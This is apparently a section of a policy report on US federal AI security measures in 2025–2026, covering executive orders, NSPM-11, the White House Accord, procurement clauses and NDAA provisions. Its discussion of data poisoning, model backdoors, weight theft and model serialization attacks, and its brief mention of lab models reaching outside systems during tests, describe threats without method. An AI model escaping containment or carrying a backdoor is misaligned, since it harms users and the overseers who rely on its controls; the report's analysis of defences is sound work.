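Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The new order also gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

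The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but did not erase the answers companies had already given. NIST's companion guidance on secure development, published in July 2024, remained available. The US AI Safety Institute at NIST, which Commerce had announced within days of the 2023 order, also survived, and Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

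The voluntary commitments may have outlived the order too. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the reporting rule never took effect, so it could not have met that condition. However, the commitments did not make anyone responsible for checking whether each company still honours its 2023 promise on weights.

The information-gathering power in Section 705 of the Defense Production Act survived because a president can't repeal a statute, and Commerce's delegated power came from the 2012 order. A later administration could therefore survey developers again without a new law, but only while Section 705 remains in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the Act's few permanent sections, and Section 705 is not among them. Congress extended the temporary sections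 in December 2025, but only until 30 September 2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft of a stopgap funding law included a further extension of the Defense Production Act. The law passed in September and, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, funds agencies until 11 December 2026. Several neighbouring extensions in the draft end on that date, and the Act's extension probably does too. If so, the power to demand reports was days from expiry in early December. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act to 2031. A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

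### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Most of it concerns faster development, data-centre construction and exports, but several recommendations deal with security. The plan says AI in safety-critical and homeland security uses should be "secure by design", with protection built in from the start, and should be able to detect signs of attacks such as data poisoning. To that end, it recommends that the Department of Defense refine its AI frameworks and that the intelligence community publish a standard on AI assurance.

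The plan recommends that Homeland Security set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which critical infrastructure operators would exchange warnings about AI-related threats. It also recommends that agencies tell private companies what they know about AI vulnerabilities. For the government's most sensitive work, it calls for technical standards for high-security data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. Unlike Order 14110, the plan doesn't propose that developers report how they protect their weights.

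The administration acted quickly on some of the plan's commercial and deregulatory recommendations. Trump signed an order promoting AI exports on the day of the plan's release. In September 2025, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked the public to identify federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, as the plan had recommended. But Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" from White House review. Despite its name, that rule was meant to replace parts of the January 2025 export rule, and its withdrawal was unrelated to the 2024 reporting proposal.

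It is less clear how far agencies have carried out the recommendations on the sharing centre, the assurance standard and the data centres. The plan set no deadlines for them, and some of the work would be classified. The secure-by-design recommendation has the clearest successor in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that directs national security agencies to protect AI from design through deployment. Neither the plan nor the memorandum requires a benefits office to do the same for its assistant.

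## What do the 2026 orders and the White House Accord require?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and NSPM-11, which followed three days later, are instructions to federal agencies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, records promises by six companies. None of the three directly requires a private company to secure its training data, suppliers or model weights. NSPM-11 comes closest, because national security agencies may turn its policies into contract terms.

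### Executive Order 14409, provision by provision

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals mostly with attackers who use AI to break into government and private computers, and much less with attacks on AI systems themselves. The table lists the order's tasks, with due dates from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

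| Section | Task | Who must act | Due in 2026 | Role of private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | None |
| 2(b) | Prioritise the cyber defence of Pentagon systems | Secretary of Defense | 2 July | None |
| 2(c) | Issue directives to civilian agencies and widen access to defensive tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July | Infrastructure operators may receive tools |
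| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury, with NSA and CISA | 2 July | May take part |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | OMB | 2 July | May apply for any grants |
| 2(f) | Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | None |
| 3(a) | Develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | May receive results |
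| 3(b) | Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Developers may take part |
| 4 | Prioritise prosecution of crimes committed with AI | Attorney General | No date | Existing criminal law applies |

The order places no new duty on any private firm. Section 4 covers existing laws on computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud, and directs prosecutors to give priority to offenders who use AI to break into computers. The priority depends on the attacker's tools, not the target, so stealing a developer's model weights using only a stolen password would still be a crime but would not get priority under section 4.

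Outsiders can't enforce the order against the government either because, like most executive orders, it states that it creates no legal rights against federal agencies. A rural hospital that never received the promised tools could complain to Congress but couldn't sue under the order.

### The directive on security updates

Section 2(c) has the most legal force in practice because civilian agencies must obey CISA's binding operational directives. Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference two days after the order that a directive carrying it out was imminent. CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June.

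The directive tells agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them put off lower-risk ones. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines. That period ends on 7 December 2026 if counted from the day of issue. According to Inside Privacy, CISA made the change because AI has increased the number of vulnerabilities people find and shortened the time before attackers exploit them. Andersen "strongly encourages" other organisations to do the same, but they don't have to.

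The directive is a general rule about patching, although Daily Security Review called it an AI security directive in advance. It should help with known flaws in the software around the benefits office's assistant, but it would not address a poisoned model, because no patch exists for a backdoor that nobody has found.

Faster updating also carries a supply-chain risk. The malicious versions of LiteLLM arrived as new releases from the project's real publishing account, so an organisation that installed every release immediately was more exposed than one that waited. Those versions were gone from PyPI within hours, so an agency with three days to fix a flaw can usually wait a day and check the release first. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, even a day's wait may be too risky.

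### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. Several companies and agencies may now be using AI to scan the same widely used program, and each may find the same flaw or report one that isn't real. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

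The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline the order had set for it. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of Defense run it, that companies take part voluntarily, and that it uses frontier AI to find and fix vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving intelligence on vulnerabilities and prioritising patches, according to CyberScoop.

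The Gold Eagle clearinghouse could make the AI supply chain safer, because section 2(d) covers software vulnerabilities in general and AI systems depend on thousands of open-source packages. Confirming reports before passing them on would especially help small projects, whose maintainers have little time to investigate false alarms. But the clearinghouse deals with mistakes in code, which leaves out poisoned datasets and stolen publishing credentials like those that let attackers into LiteLLM and Ultralytics.

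The Congressional Research Service cautions that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. It also warns that a government store of unpatched flaws and sensitive details about models would be an attractive target for hackers.

### The classified benchmark and the 30-day review

Section 3 sets up a way for the government to examine powerful models before others get them. It has four steps:

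1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose capabilities pass the threshold. The director of NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
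4. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The period also comes before release to trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum time between that release and a public one. The order doesn't specify whether "access" means a copy of the weights or only the ability to send the model questions. If an agency held a copy of the weights, that would be one more copy that someone could steal. Section 3(b) partly addresses this risk by making access subject to appropriate protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

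The benchmark tests what a model can do, which the 2023 order's computing threshold could only approximate. But the new order doesn't include the 2023 order's questions about how developers protect training and model weights. Testing a finished model for hacking ability reveals little about how its developer made it. Thirty days of access also wouldn't establish that the model had no backdoor, because no existing test can.

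The administration doesn't appear to have published the framework that was due on 1 August. Only the benchmark has to be classified, so classification alone doesn't explain the lack of a public text. Without one, a bank or a hospital can't tell which models the government has examined, how long it examined them, or what happens when a reviewer finds a serious problem. Developers outside the framework can't easily judge whether their models are near the threshold.

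Earlier voluntary agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). They didn't cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests. The new framework is open to more companies, but CRS warns that it could still leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

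### Open-weight models

The order doesn't mention open-weight models. In principle the benchmark applies to them, since the threshold depends on a model's capability and not on how the developer releases it. But the staged release in section 3 suits models that a developer keeps on its own computers. If reviewers or trusted partners find a problem after such a model launches, the developer can restrict access or change the model. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so any useful review has to happen before the release.

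A voluntary framework also depends on developers having a reason to cooperate. An American company that wants federal business has one, but a foreign developer that openly publishes its weights may not. The contractor building the benefits office's assistant could use such a model without either company dealing with NSA. In any case, a modest model that answers questions about case files would probably fall well below a threshold based on advanced hacking ability.

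### What does section 3(c) rule out?

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" that companies would have to meet before they build a new model or make it available to others. An agency therefore can't cite section 3 as authority to make developers get approval before a launch.

The clause is narrower than a ban on licensing. It doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law, take away powers that agencies already have under other statutes, or bind a later president, who could replace the order. It also doesn't cover contracts, so an agency could refuse to buy any model that hadn't been through the review.

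The administration has also gone beyond cooperation by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Developers presumably consider this when deciding whether to join a voluntary review, and it could make them more cooperative or more cautious about what they reveal.

### Does the order cover training data or suppliers?

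Six days after the order, the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney wrote in *New Executive Order On AI Innovation And Security* (2026) that it found no requirement in the order on the provenance of AI training data or on supply-chain integrity. The firm called the order "a demand signal, not a regulatory mandate" and advised companies to address risks in both areas without waiting for a federal rule.

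The order's text supports that finding. "Training data" and "supply chain" do not appear in it, and "data" appears only in section 4, which covers unlawful access to information. Section 1 makes it policy to protect American intellectual property, which could include model weights, from theft by adversaries, but no task in the order requires a developer to protect the weights.

Two provisions relate indirectly to the supply chain. Gold Eagle should lead to repairs in software that AI systems use. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants in the access framework could face more probing questions about training data, model architecture and red-team results. A participating company could presumably decline to answer or leave the framework.

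### The security tasks in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. The new memorandum applies to the Department of Defense, the intelligence community and other agencies with national security roles. Three of its tasks directly concern AI security, and all three were due within 120 days, by 3 October 2026.

Section 4(c) tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the country's most advanced AI, including from malicious distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs). The partnerships may include:

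- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint red-team exercises and security research
- help with vetting staff
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

This task best fits the policy on theft in section 1 of Executive Order 14409. It also offers developers help they can't easily buy. A company can check a job applicant's references, but it can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign service. However, the task covers only "willing" companies, and the section sets no minimum standard for those that decline.

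Section 5(e) of NSPM-11 orders a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with guidance that sets "baseline AI security practices" for national security agencies. Because the memorandum includes data pipelines in the technology stack, the baseline should cover training data as well as models and chips. At least for national security agencies, NSPM-11 therefore covers parts of the AI supply chain that Executive Order 14409 leaves out.

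Under section 5(f), the same agencies must submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. These must include ways to check that high-security systems conform to requirements and ways to sustain those systems, which ordinarily means keeping them working and secure after delivery. If every agency used the same methods, a supplier might need to demonstrate compliance only once, and agencies could compare results. But standardizing the methods would not fill gaps in the underlying science. A given test would miss the same backdoors at NSA as in a university laboratory, although NSA may have better methods that it keeps secret.

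The public record shows little of what agencies had delivered by 3 October. That is only weak evidence that they missed the deadline, because the memorandum requires White House officials to review both the baseline practices and the test methods before publication, and it allows the test methods to be classified. An agency could have finished on time without any supplier seeing the result. Until the documents are published, Congress and the press will have difficulty tracking the tasks, and companies outside the national security field cannot adopt the baseline.

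Other tasks in NSPM-11 could also affect the supply chain. A roadmap due in early September was supposed to include AI computing facilities with high security requirements, an idea from the 2025 AI Action Plan. Section 4(f) calls for exchanges where national security agencies can share data and models. Sharing saves work, but a poisoned dataset in an exchange could reach several agencies at once, and section 4(f) itself doesn't require any check on where the contents came from.

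The memorandum binds agencies, not their suppliers, but the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's four pillars (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) into contract requirements. Section 3(b) directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for example by keeping the ability to disable a system the military depends on. Agencies can grant temporary waivers.

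### What did the companies promise in the Accord?

The Accord's signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it on Truth Social as a two-page document, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). He signed it with four chief executives (Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, though the White House's December statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 commitments and host much of the world's cloud computing, did not sign.

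webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
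2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations over time.

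For two months the commitments had no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on a timetable, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Date | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
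| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee that will check compliance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes White House wording that companies only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January. Stan points out that the timetable also sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. Companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have standards, so an auditor may start work before it is clear what the company's controls should achieve.

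### Does the Accord cover data or suppliers?

webindia123's description of the Accord's four layers doesn't mention training data, model weights, software libraries or suppliers. On these points, the Accord covers less than the 2023 commitments, which included restricting access to unreleased weights and guarding against insiders.

A company could still choose to treat its supply chain as part of the first layer. A backdoor that makes a model misbehave is arguably an alignment failure, so monitoring alignment during training might include screening the data for poisoning. But a company that never examined its data suppliers would not obviously violate the Accord, and an auditor hired to check its existing controls would have no reason to fault it for lacking others.

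The Accord's clause on unintended access does protect other people's supply chains. Mascellino links it to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached outside systems during tests. A model that breaks out of a test and uploads a malicious package can harm anyone who installs it, so better containment at the six companies would also help users outside them.

### Is a voluntary approach good enough?

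Speed is one argument for voluntary measures. The Biden administration spent almost fifteen months on a mandatory reporting system and left office without a final rule. Under Executive Order 14409, Gold Eagle was running within six weeks, and the Accord's signatories had dates for hiring auditors within about two months. The best models change every few months, so a rule that takes two years to write may regulate products that nobody still uses.

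The law is another reason the Accord is voluntary. The Defense Production Act power behind the 2023 reporting duties covers only information-gathering, and Congress renews it only for short periods. A voluntary agreement doesn't expire with a statute, and companies have little reason to challenge it in court. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that binding rules would probably need new legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked.

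Cooperation may also produce more information than compulsion. Developers know how their unreleased models behave, and the government knows things about foreign hackers that it can't publish, so each has information the other wants. A company that trusts an agency may also tell it about a near miss that it isn't required to report. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

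Critics reply that a company can break these promises without penalty. Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". When asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that deceive consumers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg answered that the Accord is "a start" and that more could follow.

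Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies define its scope and scale. Each company writes its own minimum standards, picks its own auditor and reports to its own board. The Accord refers to giving customers and the public confidence, but its four layers don't require anyone to publish an audit. The benchmark is also classified and the access framework has no public text, so outsiders have to rely on what the parties involved tell them.

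The Accord still improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it gives an outside auditor and a board committee the job of checking. If the audits are serious and some become public, the complaint about secrecy will be much weaker. None of the December and January deadlines had passed by 6 December 2026, so it is too early to know.

Voluntary measures work best on problems that companies already want to solve. A developer loses money if a rival steals its weights, so it has good reason to accept NSA's help. It has less reason to trace the origin of its training data, since the work is expensive, customers can't see the result, and much of the harm from a backdoor would fall on the model's users. The 2026 measures are weakest on the parts of the supply chain, such as training data, where companies have the least incentive to act alone.

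Buyers could change that incentive without a new law. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney suggests that the covered-model designation, though voluntary, may influence purchasing decisions, insurance and lawsuits. The federal government is a very large buyer. If an agency required a record of training data as a condition of sale, suppliers would have a commercial reason to keep one, whether or not they had signed the White House Accord.

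## What must companies that sell AI to the federal government do?

A company that sells AI to the federal government must protect the government information it handles, follow the security terms in its contract, and tell the truth about both. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information must also score their own security against a federal standard and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. No government-wide purchasing rule now in force requires a supplier to show where its model's training data came from or that nobody tampered with the model's weights. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys, but set no deadline for finishing them.

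### What OMB asks of AI contracts

OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use it and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Both are instructions to agencies, so they affect a supplier mainly through its contract. Neither covers national security systems.

M-25-21 reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before using it. After that, it must monitor the system, train its operators, maintain human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal.

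The benefits office's assistant may or may not be high-impact, depending on how it is used. If it only finds passages for a caseworker, the caseworker still reads them and makes the decision. If it recommends whether to stop someone's payments, and caseworkers usually agree, it is probably high-impact. A backdoor that makes the assistant misreport certain files would also do more harm in the second case, so the category follows the risk reasonably well. The impact assessment has to consider whether the data and the model suit their purpose, which may lead the agency to ask the contractor about training data. Those questions may not uncover poisoning, because data can suit its purpose and still contain a few hundred poisoned documents.

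M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since autumn 2025, and to renewals of older ones. It asks agencies to write terms under which:

- the supplier may not train publicly or commercially available AI on the agency's non-public data, or on outputs produced from it, without explicit consent
- the agency can take its data and models to another supplier
- the supplier gives notice before adding new AI features or components
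- the supplier supports the agency's testing and monitoring, especially of high-impact systems

The first of these terms protects confidentiality and the second protects availability. The notice term does the most to protect integrity, since customers often can't tell when a hosted model has changed. But a contractor can only report changes it knows about, and the cloud company or a library's maintainer may change something without telling it.

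M-25-22 also directs agencies to favour AI developed and produced in the United States. That may reduce the chance that a foreign government can pressure a supplier, but a model's country of origin is weak evidence about its training data. An American developer that trains on the public web is exposed to the same poisoned pages as a foreign developer that does so.

### The clause GSA proposed

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates standing contracts, called the Multiple Award Schedule, that other agencies buy from. On 6 March 2026, it published a draft clause, 552.239-7001. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers would have had to include the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* traces the draft's preference for "American AI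 Systems" to M-25-22.

The draft went well beyond the memorandum. According to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, contractors would have had to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and GSA could have run its own tests on their systems. The government would also have received a licence to use those systems for any lawful purpose. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) adds that the clause covered AI sources and change management, and would have overridden conflicting contract terms, including a seller's standard commercial licence.

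That last provision could have put the assistant's contractor in a difficult position. The draft defined "contractor" as the company with the direct contract with GSA. If the cloud company's standard terms allowed something the clause forbade, such as keeping copies of customers' questions, the contractor would have been answerable for it. The contractor would have had to renegotiate with a much larger company or find another host, which is easier for a big supplier than a small one.

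In *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (2026), Letson, Fuentes and colleagues expected contractors to face "substantial and wide-ranging obligations" if GSA adopted the draft. GSA had planned to add the clause in its next round of contract updates, but it postponed that and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that it covers contractors that process government data through large language models. It would therefore still apply to the benefits office's assistant, but presumably not to a system that scores claims for fraud without a language model. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA also made concessions to industry. It dropped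 the sweeping licence, agreed to give written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause, and exempted trade secrets from the documentation contractors must supply.

The trade-secret exemption matters most for supply-chain security. Developers commonly keep the composition of their training data secret, some for good commercial reasons. But an agency needs some information about that data to judge whether anyone could have poisoned the model. If GSA reads the exemption broadly, the documents it receives may omit details of the training data, the part of the supply chain that buyers can see least. A compromise would be to let a government reviewer or an outside auditor examine the records in confidence.

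The June text was also only a proposal, and it is unclear whether GSA has since settled on a final version. The contractor can check whether the clause applies to it by looking for 552.239-7001 in its solicitation or contract.

A second proposal could affect more companies. In June 2026 the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules, re-proposed a rule on controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows an agency to protect. According to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running record kept by a company that sells compliance software, nearly every federal contractor or subcontractor handling CUI would have to meet a NIST security standard and report incidents within 72 hours. Contractors would attest to their own compliance, with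 no outside assessment. The council aimed to finish the rule before the end of 2026, and it would take effect as soon as the new clauses appeared in contracts. Benefits files contain many personal details, so the assistant's contractor would probably have to comply.

### The rise and fall of software attestation

For several years, the government wanted a signed attestation form from nearly every company whose software it used, stating that the company had taken certain security steps.

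The policy began after Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to network-management software from SolarWinds that many agencies ran. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which directed NIST to identify secure ways of developing software and OMB to make agencies' suppliers follow them. NIST produced the Secure Software Development Framework, and OMB's memorandum M-22-18 (2022) told agencies to use software only if its producer had attested to following practices drawn from the framework. CISA published a common form for these attestations in March 2024.

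The chief executive, or someone with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. The signer confirmed that the company built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, checked for vulnerabilities, and kept provenance records, which show where each component came from and what was done to it. A company that fell short could submit a plan for fixing the gaps.

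The form had two weaknesses for a product like the assistant. OMB asked for attestations from the producer of the finished product but not from the makers of its third-party components, many of whom are volunteers with no federal contract. The form also covered how a company writes software but not training data or how a model got its weights, so a contractor could have signed it honestly after downloading a base model with a backdoor.

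Nobody routinely checked the signed forms either. Executive Order 14144, which Biden signed four days before leaving office in January 2025, was meant to change that. It set out a sequence of steps:

1. Contract rules would require suppliers to send CISA attestations in a machine-readable format, with supporting evidence and a list of their civilian agency customers.
2. CISA would check that the submissions were complete and verify a selection of them against the evidence.
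3. The National Cyber Director would publish the results, naming the companies and software versions.
4. Attestations that failed could go to the Attorney General for possible legal action.

Software can sort and compare machine-readable statements, but the format doesn't make them true. The improvement would have come from the evidence and the checks, because a company has more reason to keep proper records if it expects an examiner to read them.

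President Trump removed these steps in June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, before agencies had put them into contracts. The order kept some of the technical work, including an update to NIST's framework. The White House objected that Biden's approach was unproven and burdensome, and that it put compliance checklists ahead of real investment in security. In January 2026, OMB withdrew M-22-18 through memorandum M-26-05, ending the general requirement that agencies collect the forms. Agencies must still assess the security of what they buy based on risk, and keep an inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the common form and may also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components.

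The criticism of the form was partly justified. Signing it takes little effort and doesn't protect anyone by itself. A company could have kept every promise on the form and still installed the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026. An SBOM would have helped the agency find out within minutes which of its products contained those releases, though it wouldn't have stopped the installation.

Dropping the checks along with the form is harder to defend, since the form's main defect was its lack of checks. The new arrangement may also be no less work for a small supplier, which could have to answer five different questionnaires instead of filling in one form if it sells the same assistant to five agencies. The benefits office now relies heavily on its own security staff to ask about the assistant's components and understand the answers.

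### What Congress told the Pentagon to do

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security. Section 1512 covers how the Department of Defense protects its own AI, and section 1513 covers what the department must require of contractors.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Defense Department 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address threats including model tampering, attempts to copy a model by querying it, supply-chain attacks, and "model serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in model files, as found on Hugging Face in 2024. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems against corruption and unauthorised manipulation.

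Section 1512 also required a review of the department's current practice and a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to cover gaps in existing protections and the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern. Unauthorised software poses a risk because staff can paste sensitive text into a public chatbot even if the department has no contract with its provider.

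U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. Its definition of the covered technology is the broadest in any of the federal measures so far. It takes in the system and all associated components involved in developing and deploying it, including:

- source code
- model weights and other numerical parameters
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system
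- the data used in its development
- the software used to evaluate whether it is trustworthy

The framework must address supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", along with tampering, theft, accidental exposure and insiders. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but in the statute those words are in section 1513, the section meant to lead to contract requirements.

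Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The most capable systems take priority, and the strictest requirements should provide protection similar to that for national security systems. A model that helps plan cyber operations would therefore need far stronger safeguards than one that answers questions about travel expenses.

The department must make the framework binding by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds defence-specific rules to federal purchasing rules, or by taking "other similar action". The requirements will apply to anyone with a defence contract or other agreement to develop, deploy, store or host the covered technology. They must be narrowly tailored to the task as far as practicable, so a company that only hosts a model could face different duties from the one that trained it.

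This definition leaves a gap for open-weight models. Suppose the assistant's contractor sells a version to a defence office. The contractor is covered because it deploys the system, and so is a cloud company that has its own agreement with the department. The developer that published the base model has no such agreement and isn't covered. But the data used to develop the model is part of the covered technology, so the contractor might be responsible for data it has never seen. The department could require contractors to use only models that come with adequate records, but that would rule out many open-weight models. It could accept extra testing instead, but tests can't yet establish that a model has no backdoor.

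Section 1513 also requires the department to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development and deployment. An agency should consider a rule's drawbacks before imposing it, and a requirement that drove away the best developers might leave the military with weaker systems that are no safer. But the security benefits are harder to measure than the drawbacks. A contractor can estimate how long a dataset audit would take and how much it would cost, but nobody knows how likely it is that someone has poisoned a given model. A department that relies only on figures it can defend will therefore tend to underestimate the benefit of prevention.

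Section 1513 sets no date for either the framework or the contract rules. Its only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when a status update to Congress was due. The Pentagon's existing certification scheme grew out of a law for fiscal 2020 and took years to finalise, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

It is unclear whether the department delivered the June update or the August report. In August, about three weeks before the report was due, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still owed. Both documents go to congressional committees, and neither section requires anyone to publish them, so Congress may have received them without suppliers seeing them. Section 1513 gives contractors a good idea of what to expect, but they have no requirements to comply with under it until the department amends DFARS or does something equivalent.

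### How CMMC checks a defence contractor

Defence contractors already have to protect government information on their own computers. The main clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires them to safeguard "covered defense information", largely the defence version of CUI, and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. They safeguard this information by meeting the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, such as limiting who can log in and recording what users do.

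For years the department mostly took contractors' word for it. Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was designed to check. The final DFARS rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 10 September 2025, put the scheme into contracts, and its first phase began two months later. CMMC has three levels:

| Level | What the contractor holds | What it must meet | Who assesses it under the full scheme |
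|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 basic requirements | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 requirements | The contractor or an accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI of greater sensitivity | The same, plus further protections | Government assessors |

A senior official also has to affirm each year that the company still complies. According to the Pentagon's page *About CMMC* (Department of War), a company must meet every Level 1 requirement before it can claim that status. At Level 2, it can hold a conditional status with some gaps outstanding, but it has to close them within 180 days.

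CMMC checks the contractor's computers, not the product it sells. SP 800-171 exists to keep CUI confidential, and none of its 110 requirements concerns what a model learned in training, so a company with a perfect score could deliver an assistant built on a poisoned model. The requirements would still help by making it harder for an intruder to reach the contractor's copy of the weights or the search index. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build its AI framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of schemes such as CMMC, and that extension would have to cover what a model learns in training.

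### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

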